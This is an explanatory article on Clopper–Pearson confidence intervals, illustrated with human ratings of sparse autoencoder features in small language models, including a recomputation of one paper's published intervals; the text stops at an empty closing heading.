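# Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals for the share of features that people judge interpretable

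## What is estimated when researchers report a percentage of interpretable features

A Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown proportion, calculated from a sample in which each item either has some property or lacks it. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the method in 1934. Researchers have recently used it in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. They split a network's internal activity into thousands of small units called features, inspect a few dozen, and report the percentage they could make sense of. A claim that "80% of the features are interpretable" may be based on thirty inspected features out of more than twenty thousand. The interval gives the range of percentages for the whole set that are compatible with the results from those thirty.

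### Features, dictionaries and dashboards

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. In each layer, the model's state at each token is a long list of numbers called activations. Each neuron supplies one of these numbers. It is often hard to interpret a neuron by looking for the kind of text that makes its number large, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They argued that this may happen because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so gives each concept its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the space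 of possible activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and rewrites it approximately as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a nonnegative number measuring how strongly direction $i$ is present. Training pushes the sum towards $\mathbf{x}$ and penalizes large values of $f_i$, so only a few of the $f_i$ are nonzero for any one token. Each direction, with its activation $f_i$, is a feature, and together the features form the autoencoder's dictionary. (Some studies inspect single neurons in the same way, and then the neuron is the feature.) Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

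Some features in a finished dictionary never activate. Researchers call these dead, and call a feature live if it activates at least once on a stated amount of text. The share of dead features therefore depends on the amount and kind of text used. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. With the text in passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated. The figure was 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, and 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

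Excluding dead features can change the reported percentage considerably. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* reports that 76% of the first 50 features in an autoencoder for a two-layer language model were live, and that 82% of the live ones were judged interpretable. That is 31 of the 38 live features, or 62% of all 50.

To judge a feature, a person called a rater opens its dashboard, a page that shows the passages of text on which the feature activates most strongly. The dashboard usually also includes some weaker examples and some information about how the feature affects the model's output. The rater reads the passages and decides whether the feature has a clear explanation, such as "the current sentence is a question" or "the text is about pets".

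One rater spending five minutes per feature would need 2,048 hours, about a working year, to judge all 24,576 features in a dictionary for one layer of one model. Paulo and colleagues, who worked with autoencoders that can have millions of features, called manual interpretation of each one infeasible. People therefore inspect only a sample of the features.

### Thirty features from each layer

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They mainly studied GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and trained one autoencoder for each of its twelve layers. They also trained one on a single layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model, and one on a single layer of Gemma-2B, a Google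 model with about two billion parameters. These models were small even in 2024, so the study's percentages do not describe current systems. The paper is a useful example because it reports a percentage and a 95% interval for every autoencoder and describes fairly fully how the raters reached their verdicts.

The researchers wanted to show that the autoencoders were sparse, faithful and interpretable. They measured sparsity by counting the features active on an average input, which ranged from 3 to 21 across the layers of GPT-2 Small. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how much of the model's predictive performance remained. Both measurements run automatically over large amounts of text, but people had to judge interpretability.

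For each autoencoder, two of the paper's authors together inspected 30 randomly sampled live features. They excluded a feature as dead if it did not activate at least once in 100,000 inputs. For each sampled feature, a dashboard showed the 20 passages on which it activated most strongly, plus a random selection of passages from lower ranges of activation. It also showed which output tokens the feature made more or less likely, which earlier tokens had contributed to it, and which attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) it drew on.

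The raters set what they called a relatively high bar. To judge a feature interpretable, they expected something like a clear pattern in all 20 of the passages that activated it most strongly, and the pattern also had to hold in passages that activated it more weakly. For example, one feature in GELU-2L activates when a token that was earlier followed by "board" appears again. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature activates on the second "black" and raises the model's probability of "board" as the next token.

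In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), an interim report on the GPT-2 autoencoders, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda described their inspection as "shallow investigations" of the first 30 features in each layer, which they treated as a random sample. In the later paper, the group warned that the sample was small and that raters could wrongly judge a feature interpretable or uninterpretable.

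| Model | Layer | Features in dictionary | Judged interpretable | Published share | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 24,576 | 28 of 29 | 97% | 82.2% to 99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 24,576 | 26 of 30 | 87% | 69.3% to 96.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 24,576 | 29 of 30 | 97% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 24,576 | 23 of 30 | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 24,576 | 29 of 30 | 97% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
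| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 49,152 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 24,576 | 23 of 30 | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 49,152 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 50.6% to 85.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 24,576 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 40.6% to 77.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 24,576 | 23 of 30 | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 24,576 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 24,576 | 19 of 30 | 63% | 43.9% to 80.1% |
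| GELU-2L | 1 | 16,384 | 25 of 30 | 83% | 65.3% to 94.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 16,384 | 20 of 30 | 66% | 47.2% to 82.7% |

Layer numbers start at 0. The counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and intervals. In thirteen rows, the count is a whole number of features out of 30, although Gemma-2B's 20 of 30 would normally round to 67%. The exception is layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, whose interval fits 28 of 29 features. A count of 29 of 30 would give a slightly higher lower limit, the same as for layers 2 and 4. The average over the twelve GPT-2 layers is 80%, which the paper also reports.

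The twelve GPT-2 dictionaries hold 344,064 features between them, dead ones included. The raters looked at roughly one in every 950.

### How researchers score features now

Since 2024, most of the scoring has moved from people to language models. Usually, one model reads a feature's activating passages and writes an explanation, and a second model uses the explanation to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimated that a simple version of this second step costs about $590 per 100,000 features with an open-weight model as the scorer. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the procedure in a standard test suite, *SAEBench*, where a language model scores 1,000 live features per autoencoder in about nine minutes. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the suite the de-facto standard. The *SAEBench* interpretability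 score is the average accuracy of the predictions, not the share of features judged interpretable, so a binomial interval does not apply to it directly.

People now mostly check language models' judgments, using small samples. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models evaluate explanations for 250 features and asked two researchers to rate 40. The researchers agreed with the automatic score on a pass-or-fail verdict for 95.0% and 92.5% of the features. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators redid a model's predictions on 30 features and matched it 97.3% of the time. In *RouterInterp* (2026), which concerns a different kind of network component, two human raters agreed with the model about as often as with each other. Some studies use no human raters. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated the dashboards of 25 features per autoencoder.

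The reported share can depend on who judges the features. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists separately judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286 (40%), and the panel accepted 138 (19%), including 103 that the model also accepted.

Samples of 25 to 40 are about as large as those Kissane and colleagues used, so the arithmetic of small samples matters as much for a human check in 2026 as it did for their table.

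### The observed share and the true share

The raters judged 24 of 30 features in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small interpretable, so the observed share is 24/30, or 80%. In general, the observed share is $x/n$, where $x$ is the number of features judged interpretable in a sample of $n$.

Researchers use those thirty features to estimate the true share, $p$, which is the proportion of all live features in the layer 5 dictionary that these raters would judge interpretable if they inspected every one by the same rules. This number is fixed, but it is unknown because nobody has inspected them all. It also depends on the raters, so stricter raters would have a different $p$ for the same dictionary. The definition does not require the raters to be right about any feature.

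The share of interpretable features in a sample is easy to confuse with the share in the whole dictionary. Kissane and colleagues wrote that "in all cases, the majority of live features are interpretable". This is correct for the features they inspected, since the lowest count is 18 of 30. It is less well supported for whole dictionaries, because the intervals for layers 8 and 11 of GPT-2 Small and for Gemma-2B all extend below 50%.

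### How the count varies from sample to sample

If $p$ is known, the binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible count of yes verdicts. It applies under four conditions, which the study meets at least approximately.

- The sample size $n$ is fixed in advance. Here it is 30.
- Each item has one of two outcomes. The raters gave each feature a yes or a no.
- Every draw has the same probability $p$ of a yes. This follows from random sampling. A particular feature is not "80% interpretable"; the raters would either accept it or reject it, and chance enters only through which features end up in the sample.
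- The draws are independent. Strictly they are not, because the researchers do not put a feature back after inspecting it. With a large dictionary this hardly matters. If 16,000 of 20,000 live features would get a yes, and the first 30 draws all did, the chance for the next draw falls only from 80% to 79.97%.

The last two conditions also assume that the raters hold to one standard throughout, which is a question about people and not about sampling.

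Under these conditions the probability of exactly $x$ yes verdicts is

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

The factor $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$ is the probability of one particular sequence of $x$ yeses and $n-x$ noes, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{x}$ is the number of such sequences.

Take a true share of 0.8 and a sample of 30. There are 593,775 ways to arrange 24 yeses and 6 noes. Each has the probability $0.8^{24} \times 0.2^{6}$, about 0.0000003, and the product is 0.179. So even when the true share is exactly 80%, fewer than one sample in five has an observed share of exactly 80%. For the probability of 24 or more, one adds the terms from 24 to 30:

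$$0.179 + 0.172 + 0.133 + 0.079 + 0.034 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.607$$

The same sum over other ranges shows how imprecisely a sample of thirty features measures a layer's interpretable share. With $p = 0.8$, the observed share lies between 70% and 90% (21 to 27 interpretable features) in 89% of samples. In 6% of samples, the raters would find 20 interpretable features or fewer. A dictionary whose true share is 80% could therefore produce Gemma-2B's 20 of 30 with slightly bad luck.

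### What the 95% refers to

Researchers know how many features in their sample were judged interpretable and want to estimate $p$, the share among all features. A confidence interval comes from a rule that turns any possible count into a range of shares. The Clopper–Pearson rule keeps every value of $p$ under which the observed count would not be too extreme, and researchers compute the two ends of the range from the beta distribution.

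A stated level of 95% means that if researchers drew many samples of the same size from the same dictionary and applied the same rule to each, the intervals should contain the true share in at least 95% of cases, or in about 95%, depending on the rule. Coverage is the actual probability that the interval contains the true share, for a given true share and sample size, and it can differ from the stated level.

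Coverage can be calculated from the binomial probabilities above. Suppose the true share is 80% and many teams each inspect 30 features. A team that counts 18 yeses gets the interval shown in the table for layer 8, from 40.6% to 77.3%, which does not contain the true share. With 19 yeses, the interval is the one for layer 11, which ends at 80.1% and just contains it. The interval for 28 yeses also contains it, but the interval for 29 starts at 82.8% and does not. The interval therefore contains the true share when a team counts from 19 to 28 yeses. The binomial probability of such a count is 0.980, so the coverage at this true share and sample size is 98.0%, compared with a stated level of 95%.

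Before the sample is drawn, the interval is random, so it has a chance of containing the true share. Afterwards both are fixed, and the interval either contains the true share or doesn't, though the team can't know which. A printed interval of, say, 61.4% to 92.3% therefore doesn't mean that the true share has a 95% chance of lying inside it, although people often read it that way. In the example, the team that counted 18 yeses also has a correctly computed 95% interval, but with a true share of 80%, the chance that this interval contains the true share is zero.

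Assigning probabilities to values of $p$ requires a distribution that describes how plausible each value was before anyone inspected a feature. Bayesian methods start from such a distribution and can therefore give a range that contains $p$ with 95% probability. The Clopper–Pearson method does not use one, so its interval cannot be interpreted this way.

If a table had fourteen independent intervals, each with exactly 95% coverage, the chance that at least one missed its true share would be $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%. Clopper–Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage, so for the fourteen autoencoders of Kissane and colleagues the chance is at most that high. If an interval did miss, the table would not show which one.

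## How the interval is built from the beta distribution

Before 1934, statisticians usually reported an estimate with its probable error or standard error. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) proposed two limits, $p_1$ and $p_2$, such that $p_1 < p < p_2$ holds in a specified percentage of repeated samples. They illustrated this with the binomial case, where $x$ of $n$ randomly sampled individuals have some characteristic and $p$ is the proportion of the population that has it. In the autoencoder study by Kissane and colleagues, the individuals are features and the characteristic is a "yes" from the raters.

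### Testing every possible share

Let $\alpha$ be the error rate, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. To find the limits, one takes every possible true share $p$ in turn and asks how surprising the observed count $x$ would be if $p$ were correct. The count could be surprisingly high or surprisingly low, so there are two one-sided tests, each with half of the error rate:

- Reject $p$ as too low if the probability of $x$ or more yes verdicts is below 0.025.
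- Reject $p$ as too high if the probability of $x$ or fewer yes verdicts is below 0.025.

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every share that neither test rejects. Statisticians call this inverting a test. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) defines the interval this way, and Kissane and colleagues cite it for their formula.

For the count of 24 out of 30 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, the binomial distribution gives these probabilities at six candidate shares:

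| Candidate share | Probability of 24 or more | Probability of 24 or fewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0007 | 0.9998 | too low |
| 60% | 0.017 | 0.994 | too low |
| 65% | 0.059 | 0.977 | keep |
| 80% | 0.607 | 0.572 | keep |
| 90% | 0.974 | 0.073 | keep |
| 95% | 0.999 | 0.003 | too high |

The two probabilities in a row add up to more than 1 because both include a count of exactly 24. If the true share were 60%, only 1.7% of samples would have 24 or more interpretable features, so the test rejects 60%. It does not reject 65%, so the lower limit lies between 60% and 65%. By the same reasoning, the upper limit lies between 90% and 95%.

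### Two equations for the limits

At each limit, one of the two probabilities is exactly $\alpha/2$. The lower limit $p_L$ solves

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p_L^k (1-p_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

and the upper limit $p_U$ solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, p_U^k (1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

Each equation has a single solution, because each probability moves in only one direction as $p$ grows. Suppose a computer gives each of the 30 features an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and counts a yes whenever the number is below $p$. Each feature then has probability $p$ of a yes, so the count follows the binomial distribution. If $p$ rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the 30 numbers stay the same, every yes remains a yes and a few more may be added. The count therefore never falls as $p$ grows, so a count of 24 or more becomes more probable and a count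 of 24 or fewer becomes less probable.

For any $x$ of at least 1, the probability of $x$ or more rises continuously from 0 at $p=0$ to 1 at $p=1$, so it passes through $\alpha/2$ exactly once. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, uses the same argument to show that the lower limit is a unique root. The shares that neither test rejects therefore form one unbroken range, so *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) defines the limits as the smallest and largest of these shares.

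For a sample of 30, these equations are polynomials of degree 30, and for most counts they have no simple algebraic solution. Clopper and Pearson supplied charts for finding the limits, but the beta distribution now makes those charts unnecessary.

### From random numbers to the beta distribution

The beta distribution is a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, set its shape. The density of $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ at $t$ is proportional to $t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. A larger $a$ moves the distribution towards 1, and a larger $b$ moves it towards 0.

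The link to the binomial distribution comes from the same random numbers. Draw $n$ of them and sort them from smallest to largest. At least $x$ of the numbers lie below $p$ exactly when the $x$-th smallest lies below $p$. If $U_{(x)}$ stands for the $x$-th smallest number and $X$ for the number of yes verdicts, then

$$P(X \ge x) = P(U_{(x)} < p)$$

The left side is a binomial probability for a given $p$. The right side is the probability that a continuous random variable falls below $p$, so the remaining step is to find that variable's distribution.

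For $U_{(x)}$ to lie in a very short interval of length $dt$ at $t$, three things must happen:

- One of the $n$ numbers lands in the short interval. There are $n$ choices for this number, and each has probability $dt$.
- Of the other $n-1$ numbers, exactly $x-1$ land below $t$. There are $\binom{n-1}{x-1}$ ways to choose them, and each choice has probability $t^{x-1}$.
- The remaining $n-x$ numbers land above $t$, with probability $(1-t)^{n-x}$.

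*Bayesian Quantile Matching Estimation* (2020) explains the result in much the same way. Multiplying the factors and dividing by $dt$ gives the density

$$f(t) = \frac{n!}{(x-1)!\,(n-x)!}\; t^{x-1}(1-t)^{n-x}$$

This is the density of $\text{Beta}(x,\, n-x+1)$, a result that *A statistical noise model for a class of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014) states as a standard theorem about sorted uniform numbers.

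The lower limit $p_L$ is the share at which $P(X \ge x)$ equals $\alpha/2$. $U_{(x)}$ therefore falls below $p_L$ with probability $\alpha/2$, which makes $p_L$ the $\alpha/2$ quantile of $\text{Beta}(x, n-x+1)$.

For the upper limit, $x$ or fewer yes verdicts means that $x+1$ or more did not occur:

$$P(X \le x) = 1 - P(X \ge x+1) = 1 - P(U_{(x+1)} < p)$$

Setting this equal to $\alpha/2$ gives $P(U_{(x+1)} < p_U) = 1-\alpha/2$. The $(x+1)$-th smallest number follows $\text{Beta}(x+1, n-x)$, which is the earlier result with $x+1$ in place of $x$. Together,

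$$p_L = B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\; x,\; n-x+1\right), \qquad p_U = B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\; x+1,\; n-x\right)$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$ quantile of $\text{Beta}(a,b)$.

Scheffé (1944), in *Note on the use of the tables of percentage points*, showed how to get binomial confidence limits for small samples from the tables of beta quantiles that Catherine Thompson had published in *Biometrika*.

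### Two worked intervals

When people judge 24 of 30 features interpretable, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of $\text{Beta}(24, 7)$, which is 0.614. The upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of $\text{Beta}(25, 6)$, which is 0.923. Both limits match the published table.

The interval extends 18.6 percentage points below the observed 80% but only 12.3 points above it, because the observed share varies more between samples when the true share is closer to a half. For a true share $p$, the standard deviation of the observed share in a sample of 30 is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/30}$, or 8.9 points when $p$ is 61.4% and 4.9 points when $p$ is 92.3%. A true share below 80% can therefore be further from 80% than one above it and still plausibly produce the observed result.

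A count of 29 of 30, as in layers 2 and 4, needs no beta quantiles, because the sums are short. Only two counts are at least 29, so the equation for the lower limit is

$$30\,p^{29}(1-p) + p^{30} = 30\,p^{29} - 29\,p^{30} = 0.025$$

One can solve the equation by trial and error. The left side is 0.0105 at $p = 0.80$ and 0.0480 at $p = 0.85$, so the solution lies between these two values of $p$. At $p = 0.828$ the left side is 0.0251, which is close enough to give $p$ to three decimal places.

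For the upper limit, 29 or fewer means any result except 30 of 30:

$$1 - p^{30} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.975^{1/30} = 0.9992$$

The interval is 82.8% to 99.9%. Its upper end is below 100% because the raters found one feature uninterpretable, which would be impossible if the true share were 100%.

### When every verdict is the same

If the raters accept all 30 features, the probability of 30 or fewer yes verdicts is 1 for every $p$. The test for shares that are too high therefore never rejects any value of $p$, and the upper limit is 100%. For the lower limit, 30 or more means exactly 30, so the equation becomes $p^{30} = 0.025$, which gives $p = 0.025^{1/30} \approx 0.884$. Raters can therefore accept all 30 features even when more than a tenth of the features in the dictionary are uninterpretable.

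The interval for 0 out of $n$ is the mirror image of the interval for $n$ out of $n$, and runs from 0 to $1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. For 0 out of 30, it runs from 0% to 11.6%.

Sometimes only one limit is of interest. A researcher who finds no uninterpretable features may want to know only how common they could still be. The whole error rate of 0.05 can then go into one test, and the upper limit $u$ for the share of uninterpretable features solves

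$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n}$$

This is the source of the "rule of three", by which the upper 95% limit for an event's probability is about $3/n$ if the event has not occurred in $n$ trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the formula to Hanley and recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, when $n$ is above 30. With 30 features, the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%. With 100 features, the rule gives 3% and the exact limit is 2.95%.

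The number $3/n$ is an upper limit on the probability and a poor estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

A researcher should choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the count. Switching from two-sided limits to a one-sided limit when all verdicts agree can break the 95% guarantee for some true values, even though one end of the interval is then fixed anyway. The maintainer of StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, reversed a change of this kind in 2007 for that reason.

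If the true share in a dictionary is 90.4%, the ordinary two-sided interval from a sample of 30 features misses it when raters accept 23 or fewer, which happens in 2.1% of samples. Switching to a one-sided interval when raters accept all 30 raises the lower limit from 88.4% to 90.5%, so the interval also misses the true share in those samples, which make up 4.8% of the total. The interval then contains the true share in only 93.0% of samples, compared with 97.9% without the switch.

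### Recomputing the published table

The calculation takes a few lines in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, where `ppf` is the quantile function:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

x, n, alpha = 24, 30, 0.05
lower = beta.ppf(alpha / 2, x, n - x + 1)        # 0.614
upper = beta.ppf(1 - alpha / 2, x + 1, n - x)    # 0.923

# The same interval from the built-in function
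binomtest(x, n).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")
```

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) include a similar snippet in *Position* for researchers who evaluate language models. The built-in function is safer for general use, because a count of 0 or $n$ gives one of the beta distributions a parameter of 0, and `ppf` then doesn't return a number. Park and Leemis list an interval of 0.0667 to 0.652 for 3 successes in 10 trials, which can be used to check the code.

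The fourteen autoencoders in the table published by Kissane and colleagues have only ten different results between them. The recomputed intervals are:

| Count | Distribution for lower limit | Distribution for upper limit | Interval | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | Beta(18, 13) | Beta(19, 12) | 40.6% to 77.3% | GPT-2 layer 8 |
| 19 of 30 | Beta(19, 12) | Beta(20, 11) | 43.9% to 80.1% | GPT-2 layer 11 |
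| 20 of 30 | Beta(20, 11) | Beta(21, 10) | 47.2% to 82.7% | Gemma-2B |
| 21 of 30 | Beta(21, 10) | Beta(22, 9) | 50.6% to 85.3% | GPT-2 layer 7 |
| 23 of 30 | Beta(23, 8) | Beta(24, 7) | 57.7% to 90.1% | GPT-2 layers 3, 6, 9 |
| 24 of 30 | Beta(24, 7) | Beta(25, 6) | 61.4% to 92.3% | GPT-2 layers 5, 10 |
| 25 of 30 | Beta(25, 6) | Beta(26, 5) | 65.3% to 94.4% | GELU-2L |
| 26 of 30 | Beta(26, 5) | Beta(27, 4) | 69.3% to 96.2% | GPT-2 layer 1 |
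| 28 of 29 | Beta(28, 2) | Beta(29, 1) | 82.2% to 99.9% | GPT-2 layer 0 |
| 29 of 30 | Beta(29, 2) | Beta(30, 1) | 82.8% to 99.9% | GPT-2 layers 2, 4 |

All 28 published limits match these to the last printed digit, so they were calculated correctly using the method named in the paper. The recomputation also revealed three small reporting errors.

The count for layer 0 is 28 of 29 features. The percentage alone would not have shown that one feature was missing, since 29 of 30 also rounds to 97%. Kissane and colleagues do not explain the missing feature. It may have been dead, since they left dead features out of the denominator, or the raters may never have reached a verdict on it. Either way, the lower limit moves by only 0.6 percentage points.

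The table gives 66% for Gemma-2B, but 20 of 30 rounds to 67%. A count of 19 of 29 would round to 66%, but its lower limit would be 45.7%, and the published one is 47.2%. Someone probably cut off the decimals instead of rounding them, although the rounding is correct elsewhere in the table, for example in the 77% for 23 of 30.

The paper's last slip is to describe its intervals as 95% intervals with $\alpha = 0.025$, although its formulas put $\alpha/2$ in each tail. With $\alpha = 0.025$, each tail would have 0.0125, and the result would be a 97.5% interval. For 24 of 30 features, that interval runs from 58.8% to 93.4%. The published interval, 61.4% to 92.3%, requires $\alpha = 0.05$. The researchers most likely reported the probability in one tail, but the formula needs the total for both. Anyone who uses the formula with the stated $\alpha$ will get wider intervals than those in the table.

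This shows why a paper should print the counts $x$ and $n$ in its table, so that readers don't have to work them out from the intervals. It doesn't change what the study found.

### The limits as Bayesian quantiles

Some writers describe the Clopper–Pearson interval as a kind of Bayesian interval because beta distributions also appear in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a distribution called the prior. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ and the raters accept $x$ of $n$ features, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is $\text{Beta}(a+x,\; b+n-x)$. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, and an equal-tailed one leaves 2.5% on each side.

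The lower Clopper–Pearson limit comes from $\text{Beta}(x, n-x+1)$, the posterior for the prior $\text{Beta}(0, 1)$. The upper limit comes from $\text{Beta}(x+1, n-x)$, the posterior for the prior $\text{Beta}(1, 0)$. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out this correspondence. Both priors are improper, meaning their total probability is infinite. The $\text{Beta}(0,1)$ density is proportional to $1/t$, which grows without bound near 0, so this prior favours low shares. The $\text{Beta}(1,0)$ density is proportional to $1/(1-t)$ and favours high shares.

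The two limits thus come from different posteriors, and each prior moves its limit outwards. No single prior produces both limits, so the interval as a whole is not a credible interval under either prior.

Bowyer and colleagues describe the Clopper–Pearson interval as equivalent to the Bayesian credible interval "but with the uniform prior removed". This is only loosely true. The uniform prior, which treats all shares as equally plausible, is $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, and for 24 of 30 it leads to the posterior $\text{Beta}(25, 7)$. In effect it adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the data. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit drops the imaginary yes, and the upper limit drops the imaginary no. Dropping both at once gives $\text{Beta}(24, 6)$, which leads to a different interval:

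| Method, for 24 of 30 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 61.4% | 92.3% |
| Credible interval, uniform prior | 62.5% | 90.4% |
| Credible interval, both imaginary verdicts removed | 64.2% | 92.0% |

Both credible intervals lie inside the Clopper–Pearson interval. The same holds for every prior $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, as long as the raters gave at least one yes and one no. After seeing 24 of 30, someone who started from the uniform prior would give a probability of 97.3% to the range from 61.4% to 92.3%. The interval is commonly misread as a 95% probability range, and for this person 95% is too low. Someone with strong earlier evidence about the dictionary could arrive at a very different probability.

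The choice of prior matters most when all verdicts agree. If people judge 30 of 30 features interpretable, the uniform prior gives an expected share of uninterpretable features of 3.1%. The prior $\text{Beta}(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which statisticians also use to express a lack of information, gives 1.6%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and argue for using whatever real information is available.

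### Scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts

The derivation from sorted random numbers also extends to graded scores, such as raters' scores between 0 and 1 for each feature, or a language model's prediction accuracy. The goal is then to estimate the average score over all features, and the binomial distribution no longer applies. An interval named after the statistician Norbert Gaffke handles this case.

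To compute the interval, one draws $n$ uniform random numbers, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ gaps. Each of the $n$ scores is weighted by the length of one gap, which leaves one gap over. The leftover gap is given a score of 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper limit. Repeating the draw many times gives a distribution of weighted sums for each limit. The interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the lower limit's distribution to the 97.5% quantile of the upper limit's distribution.

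If $x$ of the $n$ scores are 1 and the rest are 0, the sum for the lower limit is the total length of $x$ gaps. This total has the same distribution as the $x$-th smallest random number, which is $\text{Beta}(x, n-x+1)$. The sum for the upper limit includes one more gap, so it follows $\text{Beta}(x+1, n-x)$. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) cites as a known result that Gaffke's interval is exactly the Clopper–Pearson interval for yes-or-no data. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends Gaffke's interval for scores that take a limited set of values, and credits Vlassis and Thomas with showing that its coverage is at least the stated level at every sample size.

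## What exactness guarantees and what it costs

The Clopper–Pearson interval is one of several 95% intervals for a proportion, and for most counts the others are narrower. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether it is worth the extra width. People call it exact because its limits come from the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation, not because its coverage is exactly 95%. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, call the word misleading, because with counts no fixed rule can keep coverage at exactly the stated level for every true share.

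### Why coverage never falls below 95%

Fix a true share $p$ and a sample size $n$. The interval leaves out $p$ when one of the two one-sided tests rejects it.

The probability of $x$ or more yes verdicts shrinks as $x$ grows, so the test for shares that are too low rejects $p$ at every count from some value $c$ upwards, where $c$ is the smallest count with $P(X \ge c) < \alpha/2$. A sample reaches $c$ with probability $P(X \ge c)$, which is below $\alpha/2$ by the choice of $c$. By the same reasoning, the other test rejects $p$ at every count up to some value $d$, where $P(X \le d) < \alpha/2$. Therefore

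$$\text{coverage} = 1 - P(X \ge c) - P(X \le d) > 1 - \alpha$$

If no count is extreme enough for one of the tests to reject $p$, that test's term is zero. The argument works for every $p$ and $n$ because the only assumption is that the count is binomial.

### Why coverage is usually above 95%

Each test may reject a true $p$ in up to 2.5% of samples, but it usually rejects in fewer because counts are whole numbers. Suppose the true share is 80% and the raters inspect 30 features. A count of 28 or more has a probability of 4.42%, which is over the limit, so one test rejects only at 29 or more, which has a probability of 1.05%. A count of 19 or fewer has a probability of 2.56%, so the other test rejects only at 18 or fewer, which has a probability of 0.95%. Together, the tests reject the true share in 2.0% of samples, which gives the 98.0% coverage found earlier for this case.

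If the first test also rejected $p$ in a randomly chosen 43% of the samples with a count of 28, it would reject in exactly 2.5% of all samples. But two researchers with the same data could then report different limits. Gillibert and colleagues left randomized intervals out of their comparison.

How far coverage exceeds 95% depends on the true share. With 30 features, coverage is 95.7% when the true share is 50%. When the true share is above 88.4%, even 30 yes verdicts out of 30 have a probability of more than 2.5%, so the interval's lower limit can never exceed the true share. The interval can then miss only if its upper limit is too low, and coverage is above 97.5%. Clopper–Pearson is therefore most conservative for a dictionary whose features are nearly all interpretable.

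### Six other intervals

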